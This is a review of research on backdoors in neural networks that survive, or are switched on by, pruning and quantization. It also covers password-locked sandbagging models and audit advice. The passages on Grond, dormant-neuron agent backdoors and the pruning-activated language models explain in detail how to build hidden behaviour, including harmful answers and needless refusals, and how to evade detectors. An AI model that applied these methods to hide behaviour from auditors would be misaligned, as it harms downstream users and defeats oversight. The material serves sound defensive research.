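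Random noise allows many attempts, because each draw damages the network differently. Magnitude pruning gives the same result every time at a given sparsity, so a tester can vary only the sparsity and which layers to prune. Pruning would therefore take less compute, but give the tester fewer chances to hit the right weights.

A useful experiment would be to prune a password-locked model at several sparsities and test it with and without the password. If only the score without the password rose, pruning would have weakened the lock. Pruning a model without a lock in the same way would show how often pruning improves scores for other reasons, and pruning weights at random would show whether their size matters.

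Even if pruning worked, an evaluator might have little need for it. Pruning requires access to the weights, and *A Causal Model for Locating and Unlocking Sandbagging in Model Organisms* (2026) notes that people with that access can already bring out hidden abilities by fine-tuning. Pruning would be most useful where nobody can supply correct answers to train on, as with some open-ended research tasks. But in those cases it would also be hard to tell whether pruning had improved the model's answers.

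### Knowledge that training was meant to erase

Developers sometimes use unlearning to make a model forget particular information, such as dangerous biological knowledge. If unlearning only suppresses the information, the model may behave like an accidental sandbagger, a possibility that Taylor and colleagues also raise. Compression might then bring the information back, but pruning and quantization (rounding weights to fewer bits) would do so in different ways.

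Suppose unlearning moves one weight from 0.800 to 0.798 and another from 0.010 to 0.012. A coarse format with steps of 0.1 stores the first weight as 0.8 and the second as 0, whether or not unlearning happened. Quantization can therefore erase small changes throughout the network and leave nearly the same model as quantizing the original would. Magnitude pruning would instead keep the first weight at 0.798 and remove the second. Pruning could restore the unlearned knowledge only if the suppression depended on small weights and the knowledge itself did not. Evidence that unlearned knowledge returns after quantization would therefore not show that it returns after pruning.

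The order of pruning and unlearning also matters. *Model Sparsity Can Simplify Machine Unlearning* found that pruning an image classifier first made it easier to erase the influence of chosen training examples. This doesn't show the effect of pruning a model after unlearning, as a user might do with a downloaded model.

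## Can a backdoor be built to survive pruning?

An attacker who controls a network's training or edits its weights directly can build a backdoor that survives pruning. In the broadest test so far, one such backdoor still worked on at least 85% of triggered images after each of four pruning defences.

### What the attacker has to change

A pruning defence scores filters or neurons and removes them in order of score until accuracy on clean inputs falls too far. A backdoor survives if this happens before the defence removes the units the backdoor needs. An attacker who knows how units are scored can give the backdoor's units scores similar to those of useful units. The pruning-aware attack of 2018 did this by using neurons that clean inputs activate.

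Another way to make a backdoor survive pruning is to spread it across many filters. Suppose the backdoor has to add 10 to the network's output for the attacker's class. If two filters add 5 each, both stand out, and removing them ends the attack. If 100 filters add 0.1 each, none stands out, and removing ten of them only lowers the total from 10 to 9.

Plain magnitude pruning is probably the easiest kind to evade, because the filters that carry ordinary poisoned backdoors often have large weights already. The tests described here used other pruning criteria, so they don't show whether these backdoors would survive if a defender removed the smallest individual weights.

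### Making triggered inputs look ordinary inside the network

Tan and Shokri (2019), in *Bypassing Backdoor Detection Algorithms in Deep Learning*, attacked a pruning rule that came with Neural Cleanse. The rule scores each neuron by how much the trigger changes its average activation, and removes the highest scores first:

score = |average activation on clean inputs − average activation on triggered inputs|

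A defender would normally have to reconstruct the trigger to calculate this. Tan and Shokri supplied the real trigger, which made the test harder for their attack.

One version of the attack shrinks the activations of the backdoor neurons. A neuron that averages 1 on clean inputs and 6 on triggered ones has a score of 5. If both averages shrink a hundredfold, the score falls to 0.05, but the triggered average is still six times the clean one, and later layers can learn to respond to the weaker signal. A more general version adds a second network, trained to detect from the activations whether an input contains the trigger. Training penalises the classifier whenever the second network succeeds, so the activations for clean and triggered inputs become similar.

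In a classifier of German traffic signs, pruning removed an ordinary backdoor completely and lowered accuracy by about 8%. When the backdoor neurons' activations had been shrunk, pruning removed clean neurons first. Accuracy fell steeply and attack success rose, because the backdoor's signal became stronger relative to what was left. In a CIFAR-10 classifier with the more general version of this backdoor, pruning eventually removed it, but by then accuracy had dropped to 20%, compared with 10% for random guessing.

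These results come from only two combinations of network and dataset. Tan and Shokri tried the pruning rule on four, but left out two in which it had already failed against the ordinary backdoor. In one of those, accuracy fell below 40% before the backdoor disappeared. The rule was therefore unreliable even against attackers who did not try to evade it. Tan and Shokri also did not test whether fine-tuning after pruning would have removed the disguised backdoors.

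### Writing a backdoor into the weights

An attacker can also add a backdoor to a trained network without further training. In *Handcrafted Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, Hong, Carlini and Kurakin (2021) edited the weights of trained classifiers to create a path from the trigger to the attacker's chosen class. Before any defence was applied, these backdoors succeeded at least 96% of the time and lowered clean accuracy by less than 3%.

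Fine-pruning removes convolutional filters that barely activate on clean inputs, then fine-tunes the network on clean data. Hong and colleagues avoided editing those filters, so pruning misses the convolutional part of their backdoor. In the fully connected layers near the output, which the defence doesn't prune, they kept the edited neurons inactive on clean inputs, so fine-tuning doesn't change the weights leading into them.

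To test this, they removed filters in order of average activation until accuracy had fallen by 5%. They call this magnitude-based pruning, but it uses the magnitudes of activations, not weights. The table gives the attack success rates after pruning.

| Dataset and trigger | Poisoned backdoor | Handcrafted backdoor |
|---|---|---|
| House numbers, checkerboard | 69% | 96% |
| House numbers, random pattern | 80% | 89% |
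| CIFAR-10, square | 95% | 90% |
| CIFAR-10, checkerboard | 93% | 84% |
| CIFAR-10, random pattern | 96% | 82% |
| CIFAR-10, watermark | 98% | 81% |

Handcrafted backdoors survived better than poisoned ones on pictures of house numbers and worse on CIFAR-10. The defence hardly worked on CIFAR-10 even against ordinary poisoning, so the handcrafted backdoors' survival there can't be attributed to their design. Fine-tuning alone left attack success rates of 88–100% for handcrafted backdoors and 82–100% for poisoned ones.

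Writing a backdoor directly into a network's weights doesn't guarantee that it will survive pruning. The DFBA attack does this using a single neuron in each layer except the last. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested four pruning defences against DFBA in *Towards Backdoor Stealthiness in Model Parameter Space*, and each one cut the attack's success rate from 100% to below 10%.

### Spreading the backdoor out

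Xu, Liu and colleagues tested 12 existing attacks, including DFBA, against the four pruning defences and five fine-tuning defences. In networks backdoored by these attacks, a few filters responded to the trigger much more strongly than the rest. For ten of the attacks, the team used the real trigger to find and remove those filters, and could always erase the backdoor while keeping accuracy on clean inputs high.

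The Grond attack keeps a backdoor from concentrating in filters that pruning can easily identify. During training, the attacker repeatedly scores the filters, much as channel Lipschitz pruning does, and suppresses those that stand out. The network then relearns the backdoor using other filters, so the backdoor gradually spreads. The trigger is a faint pattern that already pushes a normal classifier towards the attacker's chosen class, so the network needs to change less to respond to it.

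The table gives attack success rates on CIFAR-10 with 5% of the training images poisoned. The last column gives the lowest rate that any of the five fine-tuning defences achieved. The Narcissus attack leaves all the training labels correct.

| Attack | No defence | Fine-pruning | Adversarial neuron pruning | Channel Lipschitz pruning | Reconstructive neuron pruning | Best fine-tuning defence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
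| BadNets | 100% | 71.7% | 1.1% | 49.0% | 13.8% | 2.8% |
| DFST | 100% | 93.8% | 3.7% | 3.5% | 12.7% | 0.0% |
| DFBA | 100% | 0.0% | 9.6% | 9.6% | 0.9% | 5.2% |
| Narcissus | 99.6% | 96.5% | 49.2% | 97.8% | 94.6% | 24.0% |
| Grond | 98.0% | 99.7% | 94.0% | 87.9% | 85.2% | 80.1% |

Some of these figures depend on how researchers set up the attack and the defence. After channel Lipschitz pruning, DFST's success rate was 3.5% here but 58.8% in the tests by Li, Jiang and Yi. Such differences can't easily explain Grond's large margin over the other attacks, since Grond survived all nine defences.

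In a further test, the defender knew Grond's real trigger. Even then, removing the filters that responded most to it lowered clean accuracy, so the backdoor evidently shared filters with the ordinary task. Xu, Liu and colleagues also added increasing noise to the network's normalisation layers. When this had lowered clean accuracy from 94.2% to 84.3%, the attack success rate was 99.7%.

The results on larger images are less informative because channel Lipschitz pruning worked badly on the network tested. On a 200-class subset of ImageNet, Grond kept a 93.8% success rate after pruning, while two older attacks, WaNet and AdvDoor, kept almost 100%.

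### Dormant neurons in language-model agents

Language models have enough unused capacity for an attacker to add a backdoor by hand. *Lazare, veni foras* (Zeng, Severi and colleagues, 2026) demonstrates this on agents, models that carry out tasks by issuing commands to a computer. The trigger can be an ordinary phrase in the user's request or in a program's output, and the model responds by issuing the attacker's command. Claude Code, an AI coding agent, discovered the core idea in February 2026.

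The method rewrites dormant neurons in the model's last MLP layer. A neuron counts as dormant if switching it off hardly changes the model's predictions on ordinary text, however large its weights are. In two of the models, Zeng and colleagues could switch off 128 neurons together and, by their measure, shift the probability of any next token by no more than about 2 percentage points on average. The last layer of the smaller model, Nemotron-Terminal-8B, has more than 12,000 neurons.

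Each rewritten neuron produces one token of the command, so a short command needs only a few neurons. With seven rewritten neurons, Nemotron-Terminal-8B predicted the full command in at least 98.8% of triggered test sessions and in none of the ordinary ones. With six rewritten neurons, the larger Qwen3.6-27B predicted the full command in 83.7% of triggered sessions. Qwen3.6-27B also completed 37 of 88 computer tasks after the edit, compared with 41 before. It attempted each task only once, so the difference could be due to chance.

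This is more direct evidence of spare capacity than the 2018 experiments, because the attacker chose idle neurons in a finished model and used them. But the added behaviour was one short, fixed command. A backdoor that made a model write persuasive lies would probably need much more of the network.

Whether pruning stops the attack is still unknown. Zeng and colleagues describe fine-pruning as the most closely related defence and agree that dormant neurons are candidates for it, but they leave open whether any particular pruning rule would remove the command. A ranking by activation should reach the rewritten neurons early, since they stay almost silent on ordinary text. Ranking by weight magnitude looks less promising. Each neuron has three sets of weights: two control when it fires and the third controls what it writes. If the attacker uses exactly one neuron per token, then under certain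 conditions

product of the three norms ≥ γ / √(Σₚ ‖hₚ‖⁴)

where hₚ is the layer's input when the model should produce token p, and γ measures how strongly and independently the neurons must write. For a one-token command with an input of norm 10 and γ = 50, the product must be at least 50/100 = 0.5. Magnitude pruning would tend to keep a neuron whose weights are large. Sharing the work among ten neurons lowers the guaranteed minimum for the largest product to 0.05, so spreading a backdoor out could help here too.

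Wanda might do better, because its score also depends on how active the neuron is on calibration text. An outgoing weight of 2 from a nearly inactive neuron with an activation norm of 0.01 scores 0.02, less than a weight of 0.05 from an ordinary neuron with a norm of 1. At 50% sparsity, Wanda could therefore disconnect the rewritten neurons from the output despite their large weights, but no published test has confirmed this.

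Zeng and colleagues did test one defence, inspecting the weights. A detector that looks for unusual norms and directions in the last layer flagged 32 of 35 edited models and 3 of 31 unedited ones. All the edited models came from the same attack on the same three base models, so the detector may do worse against a different edit.

### What the undetectability theorems prove

Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, used cryptography to prove that some backdoors are impossible to detect in practice. They call a backdoor undetectable if every efficient test A gives almost the same results on backdoored networks as on honestly trained ones:

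|Pr[A(honest network) = 1] − Pr[A(backdoored network) = 1]| ≤ a negligible amount

The most general theorem in "Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models" is about hiding a backdoor from testers who can run the network but not look inside it. The attacker adds a routine that checks whether the input contains a valid digital signature, a code that only the holder of a secret key can produce. If it does, the network gives the answer the attacker chose. Otherwise it behaves as before. This works for any classifier, provided that one-way functions exist, which are functions that are easy to compute but hard to reverse. However, a tester who reads the weights might find the routine. Pruning might also disable it, because the part that signals a valid signature is inactive on ordinary inputs.

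A stronger undetectability theorem holds even when the tester can see all the weights and the training data, but it covers much simpler networks, with one hidden layer whose weights are random numbers that training never changes. The attacker follows the prescribed training procedure exactly and tampers only with the random numbers. One version of the theorem assumes that certain problems about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions) are hard to solve, and another assumes that a faint pattern hidden in random data is hard to find. Goldwasser and colleagues did not prove this kind of undetectability for the deep, fully trained networks that most pruning studies use.

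The stronger theorem does limit what pruning can do. If an efficient pruning rule removed many more neurons from backdoored networks than from honest ones, counting the removed neurons would be an efficient way to detect the backdoor, which contradicts the theorem. So for the networks the theorem covers, an efficient pruning rule can't single out the backdoor and must reduce an honest network's accuracy about as much as a backdoored one's.

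Pruning could still destroy such a backdoor by accident. The theorem doesn't rule this out, because checking whether the backdoor still works requires the attacker's secret key, which the tester doesn't have. For the same reason, a defender without the key could not check whether pruning had succeeded.

Goldwasser and colleagues also proved that an attacker can rewrite any network as one of similar size, with one extra layer, that gradient descent never changes. This would defeat fine-tuning, though a network that further training can't change would look suspicious. The proof doesn't extend to pruning, because the rewritten network keeps working when any single weight changes, but pruning changes many at once. It is still unknown whether the backdoors in the stronger theorem can survive even gradient descent.

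Defenders may be able to neutralise a backdoor without detecting or pruning it. One method in the same paper averages the network's outputs over many slightly altered copies of each input. This works if the alterations are larger than the change the attacker makes to trigger the backdoor, but large alterations also reduce accuracy on ordinary inputs. *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) proves that defenders can sometimes weaken or remove even undetectable backdoors without access to the weights. The guarantees depend on the pattern of correct answers in the task, which the attacker doesn't control.

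The cryptographic argument is also weaker when the attacker can only poison data. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) covers attackers who convey the trigger rule to the network only through the labels of the training examples. If training can learn the rule from those examples, a defender with the same number of correctly labelled examples can learn it by running the same training. The attacker therefore can't install a rule that is too hard for the defender to learn this way. The result is about reconstructing the trigger rule, not detecting or removing the backdoor, and the defender still has to obtain the examples. It doesn't apply to an attacker who edits weights or tampers with random numbers.

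### Does evasion cost the attacker anything?

Defenders can reply that evading one score makes a backdoor weaker or easier to find in some other way, so a combination of defences should catch it. Xu, Liu and colleagues' tests of the 12 older attacks support this. For 11 of the attacks, at least one of the nine defences cut the success rate below 1.5%. The exception was Narcissus, which still had a 24% success rate after the best defence.

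Evasion had drawbacks in the other studies too. Tan and Shokri needed ten times as many passes through the data as the original training took to make clean and triggered inputs look alike well enough to defeat pruning. Rewritten dormant neurons have large weights, which make them easier for detectors to find.

There is less evidence that combining defences works. Xu, Liu and colleagues applied their nine defences separately, and a defender without the trigger would not know which one had worked. Applying all nine in turn would probably reduce accuracy each time. Fine-pruning, which combines pruning with fine-tuning, weakened backdoors in 2018 that pruning alone had missed, but those backdoors were built to evade only the pruning step.

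Grond is the main evidence against the reply. Its clean accuracy was 93.4%, about the same as that of the BadNets network, and five methods for detecting backdoored networks flagged at most 5 of 20 Grond networks. Its training targeted only one score, based on weights, yet the backdoor survived defences that use activations, disturbances or further training. On one network, suppressing prominent filters to evade that score also protected the backdoor from the fine-tuning defence FT-SAM. The defence reduced the attack's success rate to 2.4% when Xu, Liu and colleagues left out this step, but the rate stayed at 92.0% when they included it.

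Access to the training data would help the defender somewhat. A method that searches for poisoned examples found 2,499 of Grond's 2,500 poisoned images when they made up 5% of the training images. When Grond used half as many, the method found only 115 of 1,250, and the attack still succeeded 95.8% of the time.

The reply is therefore reasonably strong against attackers who evade a single defence, but weak against a supplier who controls the whole training process. Hong and colleagues argue that no defence can find and remove every backdoor from an arbitrary network, just as no tool can find all malicious code in a finished program. They suggest requiring suppliers to prove that they trained the network as instructed. Goldwasser and colleagues say such a proof would also have to cover the random numbers used in training.

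## Can pruning itself switch on hidden behaviour?

Pruning can switch on hidden behaviour if the small weights it removes were cancelling the effect of a large one. Suppose a neuron receives the same signal through 21 inputs, one with a weight of 2.0 and twenty with weights of −0.1. The weights add up to 2.0 − 20 × 0.1 = 0, so the signal has no effect on the neuron. If magnitude pruning removes the twenty small weights, the neuron receives the signal at twice its strength. Removing only fifteen of them leaves a total weight of 1.5. If the signal appears only when a trigger is in the input, the trigger can affect the pruned network even though it had no effect on the full one.

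Ordinary training is unlikely to produce weights that cancel each other out on a large scale, because weight decay favours zeros, which would have the same effect. But an attacker can train a network to contain such cancellations. The result is pruning-activated behaviour, which is absent from the full network and appears once someone prunes it.

### A backdoor that only the pruned network has

Tian, Suya and colleagues (2021), in *Stealthy Backdoors as Compression Artifacts*, built backdoors of this kind into image classifiers. They imagined a malicious trainer who publishes a network, a repository that tests it for backdoors, and a developer who downloads it and compresses it to fit a device such as a phone. The developer checks the accuracy of the compressed network but relies on the repository's security test. The attacker therefore wants this combination of answers:

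| | Ordinary image | Image with the trigger |
|---|---|---|
| Full network | Correct | Correct |
| Pruned network | Correct | Attacker's class |

Training works towards both rows at once by minimising

total loss = loss of the full network + α × loss of the pruned network

where α sets how much the pruned network counts. The full network's loss is low when it classifies every image correctly, including those with the trigger. The pruned network's loss is low when it classifies ordinary images correctly and gives the attacker's answer to triggered ones.

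Tian and colleagues used a structured form of magnitude pruning, removing whole filters whose absolute weights had the smallest sums. An automatic tool decided how much to remove from each layer. The attacker has to predict those decisions, which Tian and colleagues did by first running the tool on a clean network. The table shows results at an overall pruning rate of 30%, averaged over five networks with different target classes. The trigger was a white square.

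| Data and network | Full: clean accuracy | Full: accuracy with trigger | Pruned: clean accuracy | Pruned: attack success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, VGG-16 | 92.8% | 91.7% | 88.9% | 89.5% |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 93.9% | 93.1% | 91.6% | 96.8% |
| CIFAR-10, MobileNet | 92.1% | 91.3% | 90.8% | 91.0% |
| Traffic signs, VGG-16 | 97.4% | 97.2% | 96.7% | 92.8% |
| Traffic signs, ResNet-18 | 98.5% | 98.4% | 96.4% | 99.4% |
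| Traffic signs, MobileNet | 98.1% | 98.0% | 96.7% | 99.2% |

Before pruning, the trigger lowered accuracy by about a point at most, so even a tester who knew the trigger would have noticed almost no effect. Pruning lowered clean accuracy by up to 4 points, which a developer might accept as a normal effect of compression.

A backdoor built for a pruning rate of 30% often became much weaker at other rates, so Tian and colleagues also trained networks with backdoors meant to work at any rate between 30% and 50%. Attack success stayed above 89% across that range, except on the VGG-16 traffic-sign network, where it was 65% at the 30% rate. They assumed that the developer would not retrain the network after pruning, although automatic pruning tools often do.

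### Detectors that miss the full network

Tian and colleagues then ran two backdoor detectors, Neural Cleanse and MNTD. MNTD is a classifier trained on thousands of networks to tell clean ones from backdoored ones. The table gives each detector's AUC on the CIFAR-10 networks built for a pruning rate of 30%. AUC is the chance that a detector rates a randomly chosen backdoored network as more suspicious than a randomly chosen clean one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

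| Network | MNTD, full | MNTD, pruned | Neural Cleanse, full | Neural Cleanse, pruned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 0.62 | 0.89 | 0.54 | 0.78 |
| ResNet-18 | 0.52 | 1.00 | 0.42 | 1.00 |
| MobileNet | 0.62 | 1.00 | 0.52 | 0.84 |

Both detectors did little better than guessing on the full networks and much better on the pruned ones, except for the VGG-16 network built for a range of pruning rates. On that network, MNTD scored only 0.68 after pruning and Neural Cleanse 0.18. These scores are rough because they come from five backdoored networks per design.

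Tian and colleagues compare the weakness to a "time-of-check, time-of-use" flaw, a long-known security problem. A program checks a file, someone changes the file, and the program then uses the changed version as if it had passed the check. Here the repository checks the network before the developer prunes and uses it.

### Backdoors for the 2:4 pattern

In *Silent Until Sparse*, Guo, Brau and colleagues (2025) designed a backdoor that is activated by 2:4 pruning, which keeps the two largest of every four consecutive weights. Unlike Tian and colleagues, they worked with individual weights ranked by magnitude. They trained the backdoor into the weights that pruning would keep, then trained the other weights to cancel it. Across ten image classifiers, the stronger version of their attack had an average success rate of 4.1% before pruning and 99.9% afterwards.

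Some pruning software first reorders the columns of a weight grid to spread large weights across different blocks of four, so that fewer of them are lost. This makes the outcome harder to predict. In tests by Guo and colleagues, the earlier method of Tian and colleagues had a success rate of 99.4% without reordering and 67.9% with it. Guo and colleagues' own attack avoids the problem by keeping every cancelling weight no larger than the median of its row. Pruning then already keeps the largest half of each row, which no reordering can improve on, so the software removes the same weights either way.

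Two defences failed against these backdoors. Guo and colleagues applied channel Lipschitz pruning to the full networks, but 2:4 pruning still switched on backdoors that worked at least 96.9% of the time. They also fine-tuned the pruned networks on clean images, using 10% of the training data, and attack success stayed at 99.7% or higher. Removing the cancelling weights leaves an ordinary backdoor, and training on clean images provides little signal to change it.

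The attacked networks were slightly more accurate after pruning than before, at 92.9% against 92.0% on average, even though pruning without retraining usually lowers accuracy. The difference is too small to be a reliable warning sign of an attack.

### Language models that need no trigger

The attack on the image classifiers works only when the network has been pruned and the picture contains a trigger. Egashira and colleagues built language models that need no trigger. These models behave normally until someone prunes them, then misbehave for every user. Separate models were built for three behaviours: answering harmful questions, refusing ordinary requests, and mentioning McDonald's in unrelated answers.

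The attack is designed for a victim who uses vLLM, a popular program that runs language models and supports magnitude pruning, Wanda and SparseGPT. In this setting, all three methods remove individual weights. The attacker doesn't know which method, sparsity or calibration data the victim will choose. The attack places the unwanted behaviour in weights that pruning is likely to keep, and masks it by changing a small share of the weights that pruning is likely to remove.

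Before pruning, the attacked models scored about as well on ability tests as the originals. Among the three main models, the Qwen2.5-7B model built to answer harmful questions lost the most, an average of 2.9 points, mostly because its arithmetic score fell from 80.1% to 68.5%. The attacked Llama3.1-8B looked safer than the original, giving harmful answers to 2.0% of harmful questions instead of 7.3%.

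### Why one score predicts three pruning methods

The attacker can choose the masking weights with Wanda's score alone, because Wanda, SparseGPT and magnitude pruning mostly rank the same weights as least important. SparseGPT's score is the square of Wanda's when the inputs are uncorrelated, and squaring doesn't change the order. Magnitude pruning gives the same order as Wanda within a row when all the inputs are about equally large.

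Real inputs are correlated and differ in size, so the rankings don't match exactly, but the attack doesn't require an exact match. Egashira and colleagues took their masking weights from the lowest 1% or 5% of scores. A weight near the bottom of Wanda's ranking can be much higher in another method's ranking and still fall within the lowest 20%, which even light pruning removes. This margin also helps when the victim calibrates with different text or when training raises the masking weights' scores.

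Pruning removed over 99% of the masking weights in most cases, but about 92–94% for SparseGPT with the 2:4 pattern and about 95–97% for OLMo-2-7B at 20% sparsity.

### How well the attack worked

The table gives the percentage of answers that showed the planted behaviour.

| Behaviour and model | Unpruned | Magnitude, 20% | Wanda, 50% | SparseGPT, 20% | SparseGPT, 50% | SparseGPT, 2:4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
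| Harmful answers, Qwen2.5-7B | 9.3 | 95.7 | 93.0 | 78.7 | 86.7 | 50.7 |
| Harmful answers, Llama3.1-8B | 2.0 | 92.3 | 92.3 | 22.0 | 36.0 | 19.3 |
| Harmful answers, OLMo-2-7B | 3.0 | 94.3 | 80.7 | 92.7 | 89.3 | 70.7 |
| Needless refusals, Qwen2.5-7B | 1.1 | 93.9 | 98.4 | 51.3 | 67.8 | 40.9 |
| Needless refusals, Llama3.1-8B | 0.5 | 95.5 | 97.3 | 70.4 | 78.3 | 21.4 |
| Needless refusals, OLMo-2-7B | 2.1 | 92.7 | 97.2 | 78.8 | 98.7 | 47.9 |
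| McDonald's, Qwen2.5-7B | 0.1 | 92.2 | 99.5 | 24.9 | 62.1 | 34.7 |
| McDonald's, Llama3.1-8B | 0.1 | 94.3 | 98.8 | 9.1 | 34.0 | 4.7 |
| McDonald's, OLMo-2-7B | 0.9 | 61.5 | 96.6 | 11.0 | 53.2 | 9.0 |

Magnitude pruning at 20% sparsity switched on the planted behaviour almost completely in every case but one. In ordinary models, the same amount of pruning hardly affects refusals. The pruned models also remained useful. After pruning, one attacked Qwen2.5-7B model answered 95.7% of harmful questions but still averaged 65.1% on the ability tests, compared with 68.4% before.

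SparseGPT weakened the attack, especially in Llama3.1-8B, probably because of its compensating step rather than because it left the masking weights in place. At 50% sparsity, it removed 99.8% of those weights from the Llama model built to answer harmful questions, yet only 36.0% of the answers were harmful. In the toy example, SparseGPT would tend to add the −2.0 it removes to the one weight left, bringing that weight close to zero and keeping the behaviour hidden. This compensation works only if the signal appears in the calibration text, because otherwise SparseGPT has no change in output to correct.

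After SparseGPT pruned it with the 2:4 pattern, the attacked Llama model gave harmful answers to 19.3% of the questions. An ordinary Llama model pruned the same way gave harmful answers to 18.7%, so the attack added almost nothing.

The attack also worked on larger models. After 20% magnitude pruning, 95.0% of Qwen2.5-14B's answers to harmful questions were harmful, as were 91.0% of Qwen2.5-32B's. With SparseGPT at the same sparsity, the rate was 78.7% for the 7-billion-parameter model, 51.3% for the 14B model and 19.0% for the 32B model. Egashira and colleagues used the same settings for all three sizes, so an attacker who tuned the settings for each size might do better.

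### Defences for someone who has to prune

Egashira and colleagues tried several defences on the models built to answer harmful questions. These included replacing the encyclopaedia text used as calibration data with harmful requests paired with refusals, and restoring the masking weights after pruning. The table gives the percentage of harmful answers at 50% sparsity, or at 45% where they restored 5% of the weights.

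| Model and method | No defence | Safety calibration | Actual masking weights restored | Estimated masking weights restored |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3.1-8B, SparseGPT | 36.0 | 0.1 | 0.0 | 3.3 |
| Llama3.1-8B, Wanda | 92.3 | 93.3 | 1.3 | 35.7 |
| OLMo-2-7B, SparseGPT | 89.3 | 1.0 | 2.7 | 54.7 |
| OLMo-2-7B, Wanda | 80.7 | 86.7 | 5.0 | 71.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, SparseGPT | 86.7 | 3.7 | 3.7 | 34.0 |
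| Qwen2.5-7B, Wanda | 93.0 | 90.3 | 14.0 | 75.3 |

Safety calibration nearly eliminated harmful answers under SparseGPT but made little difference under Wanda. The 0.1% is presumably an error, since one answer in 300 would be 0.3%. The contrast fits how the two methods use the data. SparseGPT adjusts the remaining weights to preserve the layer's output on the calibration examples, which include refusals of harmful requests. Wanda uses the examples only to rank weights, and the masking weights stay near the bottom of the ranking. The defence lowered the average ability score by 3.6 points under SparseGPT and 0.9 under Wanda. It can't be used with magnitude pruning, which uses no calibration data.

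Restoring the masking weights worked well when Egashira and colleagues knew which ones they were, which confirms that these weights kept the behaviour hidden. A real defender has to guess, and restoring the 5% of weights with the lowest scores in the attacked model was much less effective, probably partly because training the masking weights raises their scores. Many may no longer be in the lowest 5%, although their scores are still low enough for pruning to remove them.

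The defender could identify them better with a copy of the model from before the attack. Someone who distrusts a modified version of a public model may be able to get the original, but they could then use the original instead, unless the modified version has a skill they need.

Egashira and colleagues fine-tuned a pruned Qwen2.5-7B while keeping the removed weights at zero. Fine-tuning on general instructions and answers improved the model's abilities but left the harmful behaviour in place. When half of the data consisted of harmful requests paired with refusals, harmful answers fell almost to zero within five training steps, and the model's abilities improved about as much as with general data alone. This fix takes little training, but the user has to know which behaviour to remove. Refusals of harmful requests would probably not stop a model from advertising McDonald's.

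Quantizing the pruned models doesn't stop the attack either. On Qwen2.5-7B, the attack was still 85% to 128% as successful as before after the pruned models were quantized to 8 or 4 bits.

### Other compression steps as triggers

Quantization can switch on hidden behaviour by itself, because it stores many different weights as the same number. An attacker can therefore adjust the full-precision weights to make that model behave well without changing the quantized one. Dardini, Stanzione and colleagues (2026), in *Quantization-Triggered Backdoors in Language Models*, did this with two models that translate English military messages into Ukrainian. Neither model swapped terms for friend and enemy at full precision, but after quantization they swapped between 56% and 85% of them. An attack built for one format often failed in another. In one model, a backdoor with an 86% success rate in the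 intended 8-bit format worked about 5–6% of the time in three 4-bit formats. The models had only about 1 billion parameters, the messages were synthetic, and each result comes from a single run.

Compression can switch on hidden behaviour even when it leaves the weights unchanged. Models that handle pictures and text turn each picture into a long series of tokens, and many systems discard most of these to save computation. Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Context-Shielded Backdoor Attack against Large Vision-Language Models*, trained models to respond to a trigger in a picture only after tokens had been discarded. Compression tends to keep the parts of the picture that stand out, including the trigger, so the trigger makes up a larger share of the remaining tokens. On a captioning test, the attack worked on 0.26% of pictures containing the trigger when all the tokens were kept, and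 on 92.6–99.8% under seven compression methods. Fine-tuning on clean compressed pictures reduced the success rate under one of these methods only from 99.7% to 53.3%.

### What auditors should test

A safety test of the full model doesn't show whether its pruned version is safe. Auditors should test the exact version people will use, with the same pruning method, sparsity, calibration data and any later quantization. If a supplier expects users to compress the model themselves, the audit should cover the common compression methods. *Silent Until Sparse* likewise recommends repeating backdoor checks after pruning and after any later fine-tuning.

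Auditors can also prune a model on purpose to see whether its behaviour changes. For language models, magnitude pruning at 20% sparsity would be a good first test because it needs no calibration data and very little compute. In tests by Egashira and colleagues, it changed the rate of harmful answers by less than 2 percentage points in five ordinary models, but raised it to at least 89% in all five models built to answer harmful questions after pruning. A jump that large would be hard to explain as ordinary damage from pruning, particularly if the auditor also pruned a trusted model of the same type for comparison.

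The probe reveals only what the auditor tests for. A model that mentions McDonald's in nine answers out of ten is easy to notice, but one that gives subtly bad advice on a single topic may not be. An attacker who expected the probe might also try to build behaviour that appears only at higher sparsity or under a less common pruning method. Auditors should therefore try several pruning rates and methods. The image backdoors built for one pruning rate often failed at others. If the behaviour also needs a trigger, the pruned model will contain a working backdoor, but the auditor won't know how to trigger it.

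Testing a network in its deployed form can also make the detector fail. Pandey and Ye (2025), in *Quantization Blindspots*, planted ordinary BadNets backdoors in two image classifiers and tried five defences as detectors. Only Neural Cleanse detected the backdoors at full precision, and it failed on both networks after 8-bit quantization, although the backdoors still succeeded over 99% of the time. On the CIFAR-10 network, the trigger it found for the attacker's class measured 215.6 at full precision, against a median of 282.1 across the classes. After quantization, the triggers for all ten classes measured exactly 27.9, which suggests that the search had stopped working. This small study tested one attack and one network design.

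Pruned networks avoid this difficulty because their weights keep the ordinary number format, so Tian and colleagues could run both detectors unchanged on them. If a developer prunes a network and then quantizes it, the best time to search for triggers is between the two steps, with a further test of the final version's behaviour.
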